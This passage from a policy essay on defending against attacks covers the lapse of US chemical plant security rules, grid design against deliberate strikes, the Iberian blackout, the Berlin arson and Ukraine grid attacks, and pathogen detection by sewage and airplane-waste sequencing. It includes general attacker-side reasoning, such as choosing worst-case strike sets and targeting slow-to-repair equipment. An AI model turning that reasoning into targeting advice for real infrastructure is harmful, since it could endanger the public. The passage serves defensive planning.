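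The program lost its legal authority on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). GAO reported in September 2026 that the authority had not been restored. CISA can no longer require plants to report their chemicals, so it has no reliable way to identify high-risk plants. Its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025, and it has cut most of the voluntary site assessments it still offered.

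Plant owners and CISA officials told GAO that the biggest loss was the vetting of workers against the government's terrorist watchlist. This was overarching protection, since one database served every plant in the program. The vetting covered about 500,000 people, found 13 on the list, and cost about $500,000 a year for about eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. People on a watchlist aren't necessarily planning attacks, so the vetting may have foiled few plots or none. Owners can't replace the check, though, because only the government has access to the list. GAO recommended a voluntary version, but DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

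The lapse has not shown whether guarding high-risk plants matters. CISA has not assessed its effects, and GAO judged the old inspection data too unreliable to use. Attacks on plants are also so rare that a few years without one would reveal little.

### New agents and artificial intelligence

Coverage is also a problem for chemical defense because there are so many possible agents. The National Academies' *New Reports Evaluate U.S. Readiness to Prevent, Counter, and Respond to Threats* quotes Timothy Shepodd, who co-chaired the committee behind the 2024 chemical terrorism study, as saying that "it is impossible to identify and prevent or counter every threat." *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, warns that AI could help malicious people find toxic substances with no existing treatment.

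Castro-Delgado and colleagues suggest that AI could improve early detection. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, a RAND paper based on five expert workshops, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to help with detection, decisions and crisis response, but also to enable more sophisticated weapons. Their paper is a research agenda, so it poses questions about how AI will change the offense-defense balance and doesn't estimate which side will gain more.

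A new agent would weaken some defenses much more than others. Detectors built to recognize known chemicals might miss it, and existing antidotes might not work on it. The treaty would be less affected, because it counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner has a permitted purpose for it, although inspections still depend on lists that members have to update. The same quantity of a more toxic agent could also kill more people. But it still wouldn't reproduce, and the first steps in a response would be nearly the same, because moving people out, controlling the airflow and removing contaminated clothing don't require anyone to know which chemical it is.

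## Infrastructure attacks, cascades and repair

Sabotage of a power line may injure nobody at the scene. The harm comes from losing what the line powered, such as heating, water pumps, telephones and hospital equipment. Unlike the harm from a gas cloud, it can reach people hundreds of kilometers away, because one failure can set off others across a network, which engineers call a cascade. The harm also grows until service returns. A rough measure of it is the number of people cut off multiplied by the hours they wait. Defenders can still lower both numbers after an attack has succeeded. Whether premise 5 of the coverage problem, that nobody can contain the harm after one success, holds for infrastructure therefore depends on how far a failure spreads and how fast crews can repair it.

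### Series and parallel systems

How many parts an attacker has to break depends on how the parts connect. *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers* (Hausken 2007) distinguishes series systems, which work only if every part works, from parallel systems, which work as long as one part does. A pipeline's sections form a series system, and two bridges over the same river form a parallel one. The weakest-link contests described earlier all involve series systems.

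Suppose a town gets its electricity through ten parts in a row, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a storm. All ten survive about 90% of storms (0.99¹⁰), so the town loses power in nearly one storm out of ten. A second line of ten parts, far enough away to fail independently, cuts the outage rate to less than one storm in 100. If the ten extra parts instead stand beside the original ten, with switches that let power through either part of each pair, the town loses power only when both parts of a pair fail, which happens in about one storm in 1,000.

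| Design | Chance of an outage if each part fails 1% of the time | Chance of an outage if two random parts fail | Chance of an outage if an attacker breaks the two best-chosen parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line of ten parts | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Two separate lines of ten parts | 0.9% | 53% | 100% |
| One line with a spare beside each part | 0.1% | 5% | 100% |

Spare parts that make accidental outages very rare don't stop an attacker who knows the layout and can break two parts. They still help, because the attacker has to succeed twice. If each strike has a 30% chance of working, two strikes have a 51% chance of cutting off the town with the single line, but only a 9% chance of cutting off either of the other towns.

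A spare path helps only if it is separate from the main one. In a model by Brown and colleagues, two power lines on the same towers count as one target, since an attack on one brings down both. The same equipment can be a spare for some people and indispensable to others. Hausken points out that two road links may be in series for a driver who has to cross both, but in parallel for a driver who can reach their destination by either.

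Ordinary cost-cutting tends to remove spare paths. Brown and colleagues observe that a company that spends only what is needed on its supply chain, where it is needed, ends up with a network in which breaking any link disconnects something. They think adding a few alternate shipping routes or moving reserve capacity would often fix this cheaply, though spare capacity in other kinds of infrastructure costs much more.

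Hausken also explains why spending on prevention can't always reduce an attacker's chance of success to zero. A television station, for example, has to let employees in and send signals out, so some way in always remains. In his formula for such targets, a fixed fraction of the undefended risk remains however much the defender spends. If an attack on an undefended station would succeed 80% of the time and the fraction is one-tenth, the chance never falls below 8%. At that minimum, 30 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The coverage problem depends on such a minimum, and where one exists, a defender has to plan for recovery as well as prevention.

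### The single-failure rule

Grid operators plan for equipment failures using the N−1 rule, which requires a grid with N components to still meet all demand after losing any one of them. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines. If this overloads another line, safety equipment disconnects it, which pushes still more power onto the rest. The rule is meant to stop such a cascade at its first step. Brown and colleagues say an operator may repeat the N−1 calculation thousands of times a day.

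Planning for the loss of any single line works well against accidents. If two lines fail independently, and each is out for one hour in 1,000, both are out together for only one hour in a million. But an attacker who can disable one line may be able to disable four on the same night. Operators can't simply extend the rule to larger sets of failures, because the number of combinations grows too fast. A grid with 5,000 lines has 5,000 single failures to check, about 12.5 million pairs, and about 26 trillion sets of four. Even if a computer could check them all, building enough spare capacity to survive every one would be extremely expensive. Brown and colleagues conclude that reliability against random failures is a poor guide to security, because a system with no single point of failure may still collapse under a planned attack.

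### Planning against the worst strike

Brown and colleagues' alternative is to look for the most damaging attack and design the defense around it. Their method has three steps, each of which anticipates the next:

min (over *w*) max (over *x*) min (over *y*) of *C*

Here *C* is the cost of running the system, including the cost of demand it can't meet. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. After an attack, the operator reroutes power (*y*) to keep the cost as low as possible. The attacker, who knows how the operator will respond, picks the strikes (*x*) that make this lowest cost as high as possible. The planner moves first and chooses which parts to harden (*w*) so that the attacker's best remaining option does the least damage.

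In a test on a hypothetical grid with 69 power lines, the attacker could cut four lines and the planner could make eight invulnerable. Each megawatt-hour of unmet demand cost $1,000. The worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour without any defense and about $421,000 an hour with the best eight lines hardened.

The best plan for hardening eight lines included only two of the four lines in the original worst attack. The attacker left the other two unprotected lines alone because attacking a different set did more damage. If the planner instead protected all four original lines and chose the other four as well as possible, the attacker's best response cost about $538,000 an hour, nearly 28% more than under the best plan.

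For the same reason, ranking assets by importance and protecting them from the top down can waste money. A city with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the center, but a city with two would probably put neither there. The best plan for a larger budget may share nothing with the best plan for a smaller one, and a ranked list can't produce both because it only adds assets as the budget grows.

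The example counts against the claim that a defender must hold everything. Hardening about one line in eight more than halved the worst loss, even against an attacker who could see every defense. But the remaining loss was large, and Brown and colleagues conclude that the attacker has the advantage. The example doesn't show whether the attacker or the defender has to spend more, because it leaves out the cost of hardening or cutting a line. It also assumes every line takes equally long to repair and counts only the loss at the moment of attack. In 2006, the group could find the worst attack on a full-size grid but not yet the best defense.

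An attacker who knows less than the model assumes can't do more damage than it predicts, and concealing some defenses can lower the risk further. In a model of a stretch of the US border, visible patrols and sensors raised the estimated chance of detecting an infiltrator from 4% to at most 11%, while one hidden set of sensors and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%. The modelers warn that the absolute figures are of questionable value and that infiltrators would eventually catch on.

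### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. This affected about 60 million people, according to *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). The blackout was an accident, but it shows how quickly a local problem can spread and how long a whole grid takes to restart.

As the voltage rose in Spain, generators began to disconnect. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and caused more generators to disconnect. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists three losses within 20 seconds that together removed about 2,000 megawatts. Automatic systems in Spain and Portugal then cut off some customers to match demand to the remaining supply. That is the standard remedy for a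 power shortage, but it couldn't stop a blackout caused by high voltage. The whole system collapsed 27 seconds after the first loss.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes many interacting factors, including power swings, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators, and identifies no single cause. A rule that checks the loss of one component at a time can miss this kind of failure, because it arises from how components respond to one another. It is less clear whether an attacker could cause such a failure deliberately, since experts needed almost a year to explain this one.

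The cascade stopped at the French border when protective devices disconnected the lines between France and Spain. A small area of France lost power briefly, but the rest of continental Europe had no significant disturbance. Automatic separation worked like the firebreaks in Newman and colleagues' forest, limiting how many people one failure could reach.

The same border links then helped Spain recover. Operators re-energized the first line from France 11 minutes after the collapse and the link to Morocco 20 minutes after that, according to the timeline ENTSO-E (2025) published in May. Meanwhile, several Spanish hydroelectric plants carried out a "black start," starting up without power from the grid. Each plant supplied a small separate area, called an island, and operators later joined the islands. Portugal's two black-start plants failed at first and succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, almost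 four and five hours after the collapse.

Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 00:22, after nearly 12 hours, and Spain finished at about 04:00. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that Spain was meeting only 43% of expected demand by 22:00. By 07:00, the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had restored 99.95% of demand. The average customer probably waited about ten hours for power. Recovery was this quick largely because most equipment had switched itself off and still worked.

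### A fire in Berlin

Arson damages equipment, so recovery takes longer. Early on 3 January 2026, in freezing weather, attackers set fire to high-voltage cables in southwest Berlin. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (Frymark, 2026) reports that about 45,000 households, or roughly 100,000 people, lost power, along with more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes. *Berlin to restore power after arson attack causes record outage* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the outage also affected mobile phones, heating and trains, and that the army came to help. A far-left group claimed responsibility. The cables ran together where the fire broke out, so one fire cut off a supply that might have survived the loss of any single cable.

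Engineers restored service long before they could repair the damage. Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supplies to 4,000 more customers and 180 businesses were restored* (2026) explains how the city's grid operator fed some streets from other parts of the network, starting with care homes. Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026) reports that by midday on 6 January all 74 care homes had power, but about 24,700 households still had none. The last customers got power back on 7 January, after around 100 hours, which Stromnetz Berlin's *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026) calls the longest outage in the city's postwar history. The district still depended on a temporary line. The company added a second one within days, but Stromnetz Berlin's *After an arson attack on the power grid* (2026) estimates that rebuilding the original connection will take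 months.

If reconnection went at a steady pace between these reports, the district lost about 3 million household-hours of electricity. It would have lost 4.5 million if every household had waited for the last reconnection, so reconnecting households in stages cut the loss by about a third. The Iberian accident caused roughly 90 times as many person-hours of outage as the Berlin fire, although the average person affected in Berlin waited much longer for power.

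Lidovky.cz's *Tisíce domácností a podniků zůstává v Berlíně bez elektřiny* (2026) reports that the same group had claimed a September 2025 arson attack that cut power to 50,000 people in southeast Berlin for 60 hours. Two successful attacks in one city within four months support the first three premises of the coverage problem, because determined attackers found unprotected places. But neither outage spread beyond part of the city.

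An expert commission that reviewed the January attack concluded in July that Berlin had solved the problem within days but was unprepared for a larger, longer or more complicated emergency, according to European Pravda's *Масштабный блэкаут в Берлине признали следствием террористической атаки* (2026). The commission recommended more federal money for preparation and a new city official in charge of resilience. The mayor said a package of 66 measures was already under way.

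### Repeated attacks in Ukraine

Repair is much harder when the attacker keeps attacking. From October 2022, Russia repeatedly struck Ukraine's power plants and substations with missiles and drones. A barrage on 23 November 2022 disconnected all of Ukraine's nuclear plants from the grid and left most consumers without electricity. Engineers reconnected the plants within about two days, but scheduled power cuts lasted through much of the winter. By April 2023, Ukraine had recovered enough to export electricity again.

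In the spring of 2024, Russia concentrated its strikes on power stations, which take much longer to rebuild than most other parts of a grid. Ukrainian officials estimated that the strikes destroyed or disabled about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity within a few months, and long scheduled power cuts returned. Attackers can shift to targets that are slow to repair, just as they move from guarded targets to unguarded ones. Few terrorists could mount a similar campaign, since it took the resources of a large state. But it is the clearest evidence that fast repair alone can't limit losses against an enemy who can strike for years.

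### What limits repair

The average number of broken parts equals the number that break each month multiplied by the number of months a repair takes. If attackers disable two large pieces of equipment a month and each takes three days to repair, there will usually be nothing out of service. If each instead takes a year to replace, an average of 24 will be missing at once.

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, are the usual example of slow replacement. Manufacturers build most of them to order, often with a wait of more than a year, and the largest weigh hundreds of tonnes and are hard to move. Keeping spares can cut the wait from a year to weeks. An operator that loses two transformers a month and waits a year for each replacement needs 24 spares to keep up indefinitely, because it will lose 24 transformers before the first replacement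 arrives.

Spare transformers are a kind of overarching protection, since one spare can replace a broken transformer at any site it fits. A grid with hundreds of similar sites might need only a few dozen spares, because the number needed would depend on how many attacks succeed, not on how many sites exist. This advantage shrinks if every transformer has its own design, so it helps to standardize designs before an attack.

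Attacks through software can be quicker to undo, as long as people can still run the equipment by hand. In December 2015, hackers took control of computers at several Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and operated the switches manually, restoring power within about six hours. This kind of recovery requires switches with manual controls and enough staff who know how to use them, both of which tend to disappear as companies automate. AI that finds software flaws could make such attacks more common, or help operators fix the flaws first.

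Operators can also prepare a grid to split into islands, so that part of it stays on while the rest is down. The Iberian black starts showed that this is difficult. Each island has to balance its own supply and demand exactly, with few generators to absorb mistakes, and its operators have to be able to talk to each other when ordinary phones may have stopped working. ENTSO-E's recommendations after the blackout cover black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. Cold weather can also delay repairs when residents most need heating. In Berlin, Lidovky.cz reports, crews could repair some damaged parts only above freezing.

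Skilled staff are probably the hardest resource to stockpile. A company can borrow line crews from a neighbor after a local attack, but not if the neighbor has been attacked as well. A pandemic could leave crews short-staffed everywhere at once, which is one reason to protect essential workers from infection.

### Deaths in long outages

Short power outages kill few people, though counts of only the obvious deaths miss some. At least seven people died in Spain in the 2025 blackout, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Three were members of one family who died of carbon monoxide poisoning, probably from a faulty generator, and another died in a house fire. New York City lost power for about a day in the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States. Epidemiologists later compared the city's death records with the usual number of deaths and estimated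 about 90 extra deaths, mostly from illness.

Outages that last for months are far deadlier, but their effects are hard to separate from those of the disasters that cause them. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some homes had no power for most of a year. The official estimate is 2,975 more deaths than expected in the first six months, or nearly one in 1,000 residents. At that rate, a country of 100 million people would lose about 90,000. The outage caused only some of the deaths in Puerto Rico, because the storm also damaged roads, homes and hospitals. However, the death rate could be higher in a country entirely without power, because it would have less outside help than Puerto Rico received from the mainland.

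The average Iberian customer waited about ten hours for power, while many Puerto Ricans waited months, so the two cases are too different to show exactly how deaths rise with time. Deaths probably rise more than in proportion to an outage's length, because batteries and generator fuel run out within days, water systems lose pressure, and people run short of medicine. If so, cutting an outage in half would more than halve the deaths.

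### Whether repair caps the loss

Fast repair appears to cap the harm from a local attack. The Berlin fire could cut off only the part of the city that the cables supplied, and crews could shorten the outage by drawing on the rest of the network and the country.

Repair limits harm less well as the damage grows, if the number of crews stays the same. Suppose each broken site cuts power to 10,000 people and crews can fix two sites a day. If an attack breaks four sites, 20,000 people wait one day and another 20,000 wait two, for a total of 60,000 person-days without power. If it breaks eight, the total is 200,000, more than three times as much for twice the damage, because more people lose power and the last of them wait longer. To come closer to capping the harm, a government would need help that grows with the size of the attack, such as crews, generators and spares from regions the attack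 didn't reach.

Such help could fail in three ways. Attackers could destroy equipment faster than factories replace it, as Russia did in 2024. A single cause, such as a flaw in control software that every region uses, could disable the regions that were supposed to send help. Attackers could also strike services that repair depends on, including telephones, fuel deliveries and the power that plants need to restart.

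Unlike a contagious disease, even the worst blackout can't spread beyond the networks connected to it, and its damage doesn't multiply in places that recover. But a national outage lasting many months could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Spares for the equipment that takes longest to replace, automatic separation between regions, and crews who can restart a grid by hand would probably do most to prevent that.

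## Detecting an outbreak without watching every release site

Premise 5 of the coverage problem, that nobody can contain the harm after one attack succeeds, is most plausible for a disease that spreads from person to person. If infections double every three days and nothing slows them, one case in the United States becomes 340,000, or 0.1% of the population, in about 55 days. Everyone else catches the disease in the next 30 days.

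The same spread also makes the outbreak easier to find. A gas detector has to be where the gas is, but a sensor for a contagious disease only has to be somewhere that infected people will go in the following weeks. Suppose a network samples the sewage of 13 million Americans. If 0.1% of the country has caught the disease and it has spread evenly, about 13,000 infected people live upstream of the samplers, wherever the outbreak began.

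### Air sampling at chosen sites

BioWatch is the main American program for detecting a biological attack. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started it in 2003, two years after the anthrax letters. The program puts air collectors on buildings and in subways and airports, and workers remove the filters and test them for particular pathogens. WUSF (2015), a public radio station, reported that a result could take up to 36 hours and that the program had a budget of $87 million in 2014. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* lists 32 metropolitan areas with BioWatch in 2025.

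The first three premises of the coverage problem apply fully to this design. A collector detects only what passes through it, so places without one are unprotected, and the laboratory tests only for agents on its list.

Government auditors have doubted whether BioWatch works even where it has collectors. DHS wanted it to detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but after 12 years the department still had no technical requirements for measuring whether it could, HSToday reported. GAO found that DHS's tests could not support conclusions about the system's ability to detect attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). No real attack had tested it either. DHS replied that any complex technical system has limitations and that BioWatch can warn health officials before exposed people would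 typically fall ill, but it generally agreed with GAO that it should not upgrade the system until it had established what the existing one could do. A National Academies committee had already called for better testing and closer work with public health departments in 2011.

DHS then planned a replacement that would monitor the air with sensors and use an algorithm to flag anything unusual. GAO's *Biodefense* warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can give off signals in the same range as a biological agent, which increases false alarms.

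BioWatch has continued after the closure of the office that ran it. Congress's 2026 spending bill led DHS to disperse that office's staff and programs across the department (Coyle, 2026, *DHS CWMD Office to Close*). That year, DHS offered local agencies up to $10 million, in about 20 awards, to run collectors and deliver samples (Sweetspot, *Homeland Security BioWatch Program*). The defense association AFCEA reports that the administration's 2027 budget proposal would keep funding BioWatch. In September, DHS officials promised "large investments" in detection (FedScoop, 2026, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*).

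### How sequencing flags an unknown agent

Most laboratory tests, including PCR tests, look for a genetic sequence chosen in advance, so they work badly on new pathogens. The virus that caused the 2002 SARS outbreak shared only about half its sequence with other coronaviruses, and RAND researchers think today's multi-pathogen tests might have missed it. Metagenomic sequencing is an alternative that reads the genetic material of everything in a sample at once.

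Sequencing flags an unknown agent in several steps:

1. Staff collect a sample that mixes material from many people, such as a day's sewage or a batch of nasal swabs.
2. They extract the genetic material and usually convert any RNA into DNA, the form that most sequencing machines read. Skipping this step would hide whole categories of virus.
3. The machine reads millions or billions of fragments chosen at random. Each result, called a read, is typically 100 to 200 genetic letters long in sewage and about 1,000 in swabs.
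4. Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms. Most reads come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewer itself. Only about one read in 10,000 comes from a human virus.
5. Software searches the reads for anything suspicious.
6. People examine what the software flagged, and investigate further if they can't explain it.

One way to do step 5 is to look for a sequence that matches nothing known, was absent from earlier samples and then keeps turning up. Sequencing machines make many errors, and each can look like a new sequence, but random errors are unlikely to produce the same one several days in a row. Another method looks for sequences whose share of the sample grows exponentially, as it would in an outbreak. Software can also look for chimeras, reads in which part of a known virus runs directly into something that doesn't belong there, which can be a sign of genetic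 engineering.

Because the machine reads everything, one run covers all the pathogens in the sample, however many an attacker could have chosen from.

### RAND's silent scenario

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much sequencing the United States would need to catch a pathogen that spreads through the air for months before anyone has symptoms, which it calls the silent scenario. Doctors can't report unusual patients until symptoms appear. HIV, for example, spread unnoticed from 1959 or earlier until doctors in Los Angeles reported a cluster of patients in 1981.

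They assumed that infections double every 1.6 days, roughly the speed at which COVID-19 appeared to spread in China after the government lifted its restrictions in December 2022. At that speed, half the population has caught the disease by day 44. They aren't sure a disease could spread that fast without symptoms, but they know of no reason it couldn't, and they wanted a margin of safety. They aimed to raise the alarm at least a week before half of essential workers had caught the disease, which means detecting it by the time 2.4% of the population has been infected. They rounded this down to 1%.

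The number of reads needed per day, *n*, then follows from a formula:

*n* = (*o* × *g* × 2^(τ/*d*)) / (*I* × *a* × (*l* − *k* + 1))

Here *o* is how many times the same stretch of the unknown genome must appear in the reads before the software flags it, and *g* is the length of that genome. *I* is the share of people infected on the day of detection, and *a* is the share of reads that would come from the pathogen if everyone were infected. *l* is the length of a read, and *k* is the length of the stretch. The last part of the numerator accounts for the outbreak's growth during the τ days it takes to process a sample, where *d* is the doubling time.

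Patel and colleagues required 100 sightings of one particular 100-letter stretch of a 30,000-letter genome, about the size of the COVID-19 virus's. A typical sewage read covers much less than 1% of such a genome, so meeting that requirement takes nearly 40,000 reads from the virus. Perhaps one read in a million in the sample comes from the virus.

The report's headline recommendation is to sequence 145 billion short reads a day from airplane wastewater at ten major airports, and 16 million long reads a day from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. Its detailed calculation instead gives about 90 billion short reads and 515 million long ones. The difference in the wastewater figures isn't important, because the formula gives roughly the higher one if reads are 150 letters long instead of 180. The swab figures differ by a factor of 32, presumably because of different assumptions about read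 length or the amount of virus in each swab, so the swab requirement is much less certain.

Based on the detailed figures, the estimated cost of each system is about $130 million a year, or $260 million for both, which is less than a dollar per American. The estimate is rough because it assumes that staff, computing and laboratory work cost as much as the sequencing.

### What programs sequence now

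The largest American effort of this kind is CASPER, a network that sequences city sewage. University laboratories started it with the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group now part of the nonprofit SecureBio. By the end of 2025, CASPER had sampled 27 sites in nine states, serving about 13 million people. The Observatory also collects nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston. The table compares RAND's requirement with results SecureBio (2026) published in March.

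| | RAND's requirement | Current programs |
|---|---|---|
| Short reads from wastewater | 145 billion a day | 1.3 trillion in total |
| Nasal swabs | 10,000 a day | Just over 16,000 in total |
| Time from sample to result | 1 day (swabs), 2 days (wastewater) | 7 days at best (wastewater) |

All the sewage reads CASPER had published by March would meet RAND's requirement for nine days, and all its swab reads would last less than two days. But the program is growing. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) received $3.03 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy to expand its wastewater sequencing to three large runs a week. At about 25 billion reads per run, that averages 11 billion a day, or 7% of RAND's requirement.

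Sampling airplane waste may greatly reduce the sequencing needed to detect an outbreak. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, compared waste from planes at Boston's airport with sewage from a nearby treatment plant. Human viruses made up about 13 times as large a share of the airplane samples, probably because the waste hadn't picked up bacteria from miles of sewer pipe. RAND's figure of 145 billion reads a day was based on the concentration in city sewage, so it would fall to about 11 billion if the 13-fold advantage holds elsewhere. The study covered only four days of samples from one airport in one season.

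McLaren estimates that when one person in 1,000 has the COVID-19 virus, detecting it takes about $1,000 of sequencing in city sewage and $75 in airplane waste. RAND's system would cost $180,000 a day to find a pathogen ten times as common. The main reason is presumably that software can identify a known virus from any part of its genome, whereas RAND's method has to detect the same stretch of an unknown pathogen's genome repeatedly. The low cost of detecting known viruses is therefore weak evidence that detecting new ones would be cheap.

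One CASPER sample contained measles from a single infected person among more than a million people, and the network had detected measles 21 times by March. SecureBio cautions that nobody has counted how many cases the network missed. A project in Missouri found bird flu in sewage in the spring of 2024 without looking for it specifically, according to a review of the study on PREreview, a site for comments on unpublished research. Both viruses were already known, and none of the programs has yet caught a dangerous pathogen that was new to science.

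### What delay costs

If an outbreak is detected when 0.1% of the population has caught the disease, about ten doublings remain before everyone has caught it (0.1% × 2¹⁰ ≈ 100%). If cases double every three days, that takes 30 days. Each day between taking the sample and acting on it uses up one of those 30 days, and each three-day delay doubles the number of people infected when the response begins.

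| Days from sample to action | Infected when action starts (3-day doubling) | Days left | Infected when action starts (1.6-day doubling) | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30 | 0.1% | 16 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 27 | 0.4% | 13 |
| 7 | 0.5% | 23 | 2% | 9 |
| 14 | 2.5% | 16 | 43% | 2 |
| 21 | 13% | 9 | Everyone | 0 |

In the United States, 0.5% is 1.7 million people and 13% is about 44 million. Even a response that stopped all further spread at once would leave outbreaks of these sizes, so the delay largely determines how far the harm can be limited. The table slightly overstates infections for long delays because it leaves out the slowdown that comes as an outbreak runs out of people to infect. In the simplest model with that slowdown, about half the population has caught the disease by day 30.

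Infrequent sampling adds to the processing delay. CASPER collects samples weekly, so an outbreak that crosses the detection threshold the day after a collection isn't sampled for another six days. With a seven-day turnaround, the average total delay is about ten days, enough for infections to increase roughly tenfold. SecureBio expects to cut the turnaround to five days and, with heavy investment, to three.

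A network can compensate for delays by sequencing more, but this gets expensive when a disease spreads fast. In RAND's formula, doubling the number of reads halves the share of people who must be infected before the system detects the outbreak. This gains one doubling time, which is three days for the slower disease but only 1.6 for the faster one. If wastewater turnaround took the seven days that CASPER has achieved instead of the two that RAND assumes, the silent scenario would need almost nine times as much sequencing. That is more than a trillion reads a day, costing over $1 billion a year. Faster couriers and laboratories would probably be a much cheaper way to gain the same five days.

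### False alarms

BioWatch issued dozens of false alarms in its first 12 years. Sequencing networks will have them too, because some fragments will look odd when a network reads billions a day. In early 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory's software flagged reads that joined part of cytomegalovirus, a common human virus, to a synthetic sequence. The most likely source was laboratory waste from work on a vaccine. The flagged sequence was engineered, but it wasn't a threat.

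Attacks are so rare that even a good detection system will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an engineered outbreak has a 1% chance of starting in any year, and the system would certainly catch it but gives one false alarm a month. Then only about one alarm in 1,200 is real, and no government would close schools because of a single alarm.

Follow-up tests can fix this, but they take time. If a second test clears 99% of false alarms, about one in 13 of the remaining alarms is real. After another such test, about nine in ten are real. If each test takes three days, the two use six of the 30 days.

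A second test adds little unless it is independent of the first. Another sample from the same sewer would contain the same vaccine waste, but a nasal swab would not. Laboratory waste also wouldn't spread to other cities or double every few days, so the growth of a contagious outbreak helps separate real alarms from false ones. Officials can't wait for growth to confirm an alarm about a single cloud of something that doesn't spread, which makes BioWatch's false alarms harder to deal with.

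The number of anomalies people can check also limits a network's sensitivity. SecureBio's human reviewers were nearly overwhelmed before AI models took over the clear-cut cases, and DHS is now seeking better algorithms through a prize competition (Camden, 2026, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*).

### Gaps in the network

CASPER covers about 4% of Americans. A system like BioWatch would miss most attacks if it left out the other 96%. With a contagious disease, an attacker who picks a town without sensors mostly delays detection and can't keep the outbreak hidden. If the outbreak in the sampled cities runs six days behind the rest of the country and cases double every three days, four times as many people will have caught the disease by the time it is detected as there would be without the lag.

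RAND's design is meant to trigger protective measures across the whole country, so it doesn't have to locate the outbreak and needs only a few collection points. The alarm comes late by design, when the outbreak is already nationwide. A network that watched the city where the outbreak started could detect it much earlier, because 0.1% of the population is 1,000 people in a city of one million and 340,000 in the whole country. If the outbreak doubles every three days, the difference is about 25 days, possibly enough to contain it in one place. But to gain those 25 days wherever an outbreak began, a government would need sensors in every city, and the coverage problem would partly return.

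Each kind of sample can miss some outbreaks or detect them late. Airplane waste gives early warning of a disease arriving from abroad but may lag behind an outbreak that starts at home, so Patel and colleagues would combine it with nasal swabs. McLaren adds that planes carry far fewer people than a large treatment plant serves, so their waste may miss rare infections. City sewage excludes the roughly one-fifth of American households that have septic tanks. Swabs and sewage may both miss diseases that spread mainly through blood or sex, so SecureBio has begun studying the blood supply.

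Other countries can fill some gaps. The British government has announced a program to sequence samples from hospital patients with severe respiratory infections. Patel and colleagues think it could become the best example of pathogen-agnostic detection at scale. The program would probably catch a new disease like SARS early, but it wouldn't help much in the silent scenario because it samples patients who are already very ill.

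### Agents that don't spread between people

Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the harm stays local, as it does with chemicals, although a large outdoor release could still harm many thousands of people. Sewage sequencing is also much less useful against such agents, because nobody outside the affected area gets infected and carries the agent to distant sensors.

The case for air sampling is strongest for anthrax. People exposed to it usually fall ill days later, and antibiotics work far better before symptoms begin, so a warning within 36 hours could save many lives. But the warning comes only if a collector was in the right place and the test worked, and DHS hasn't shown how often the test would work. The alternative is to rely on doctors, as the United States did in 2001, when a physician in Florida recognized the disease in the first victim of the anthrax letters.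 This costs little and works wherever there are doctors, but the first patients are already very ill by the time a doctor recognizes the disease.

### An alarm that nobody acts on

Detection saves lives only if a response follows. Patel and colleagues say they assume a near-ideal response, in which officials act quickly and the public largely complies, to test the equipment separately from the people using it.

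The response to COVID-19 was slower. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Most European countries and American states waited until mid-March to impose major restrictions, about nine weeks after the genome appeared. An alarm two weeks earlier would have made little difference to a government that wasn't going to act until its hospitals filled. Early warning greatly helped governments that were ready to use it. South Korea and Taiwan used the early weeks to prepare tests and trace contacts, and both kept deaths in 2020 far below those in Europe or the United States.

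The silent scenario would be a harder test of political will than COVID-19. Sequencing can show that something new is spreading, but not how dangerous the disease will be. Officials would have to ask people to change their lives because of a sequence found in sewage, before any patients had appeared. If they waited three weeks for the first illnesses, they would have nine days left with the three-day doubling time and none with the faster one.

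Governments can make that decision easier by agreeing beforehand on cheap early steps. Laboratories could use the new sequence to design a PCR test, which is far better than sequencing for checking many people for one known target. That would show within days who is infected and whether they are getting sick, while factories and hospitals prepare to distribute respirators and clean the air.

A sequencing network would also be easier to test than BioWatch. Patel and colleagues propose first adding simulated outbreaks to real data, then adding harmless stand-in viruses to real samples and airplane lavatories, and finally checking whether the system detects new variants of influenza and COVID-19 before they become common. Such variants appear regularly, so they would provide a realistic test almost every year, which officials could also use to practice making the decision.

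## Protection that works against any pathogen

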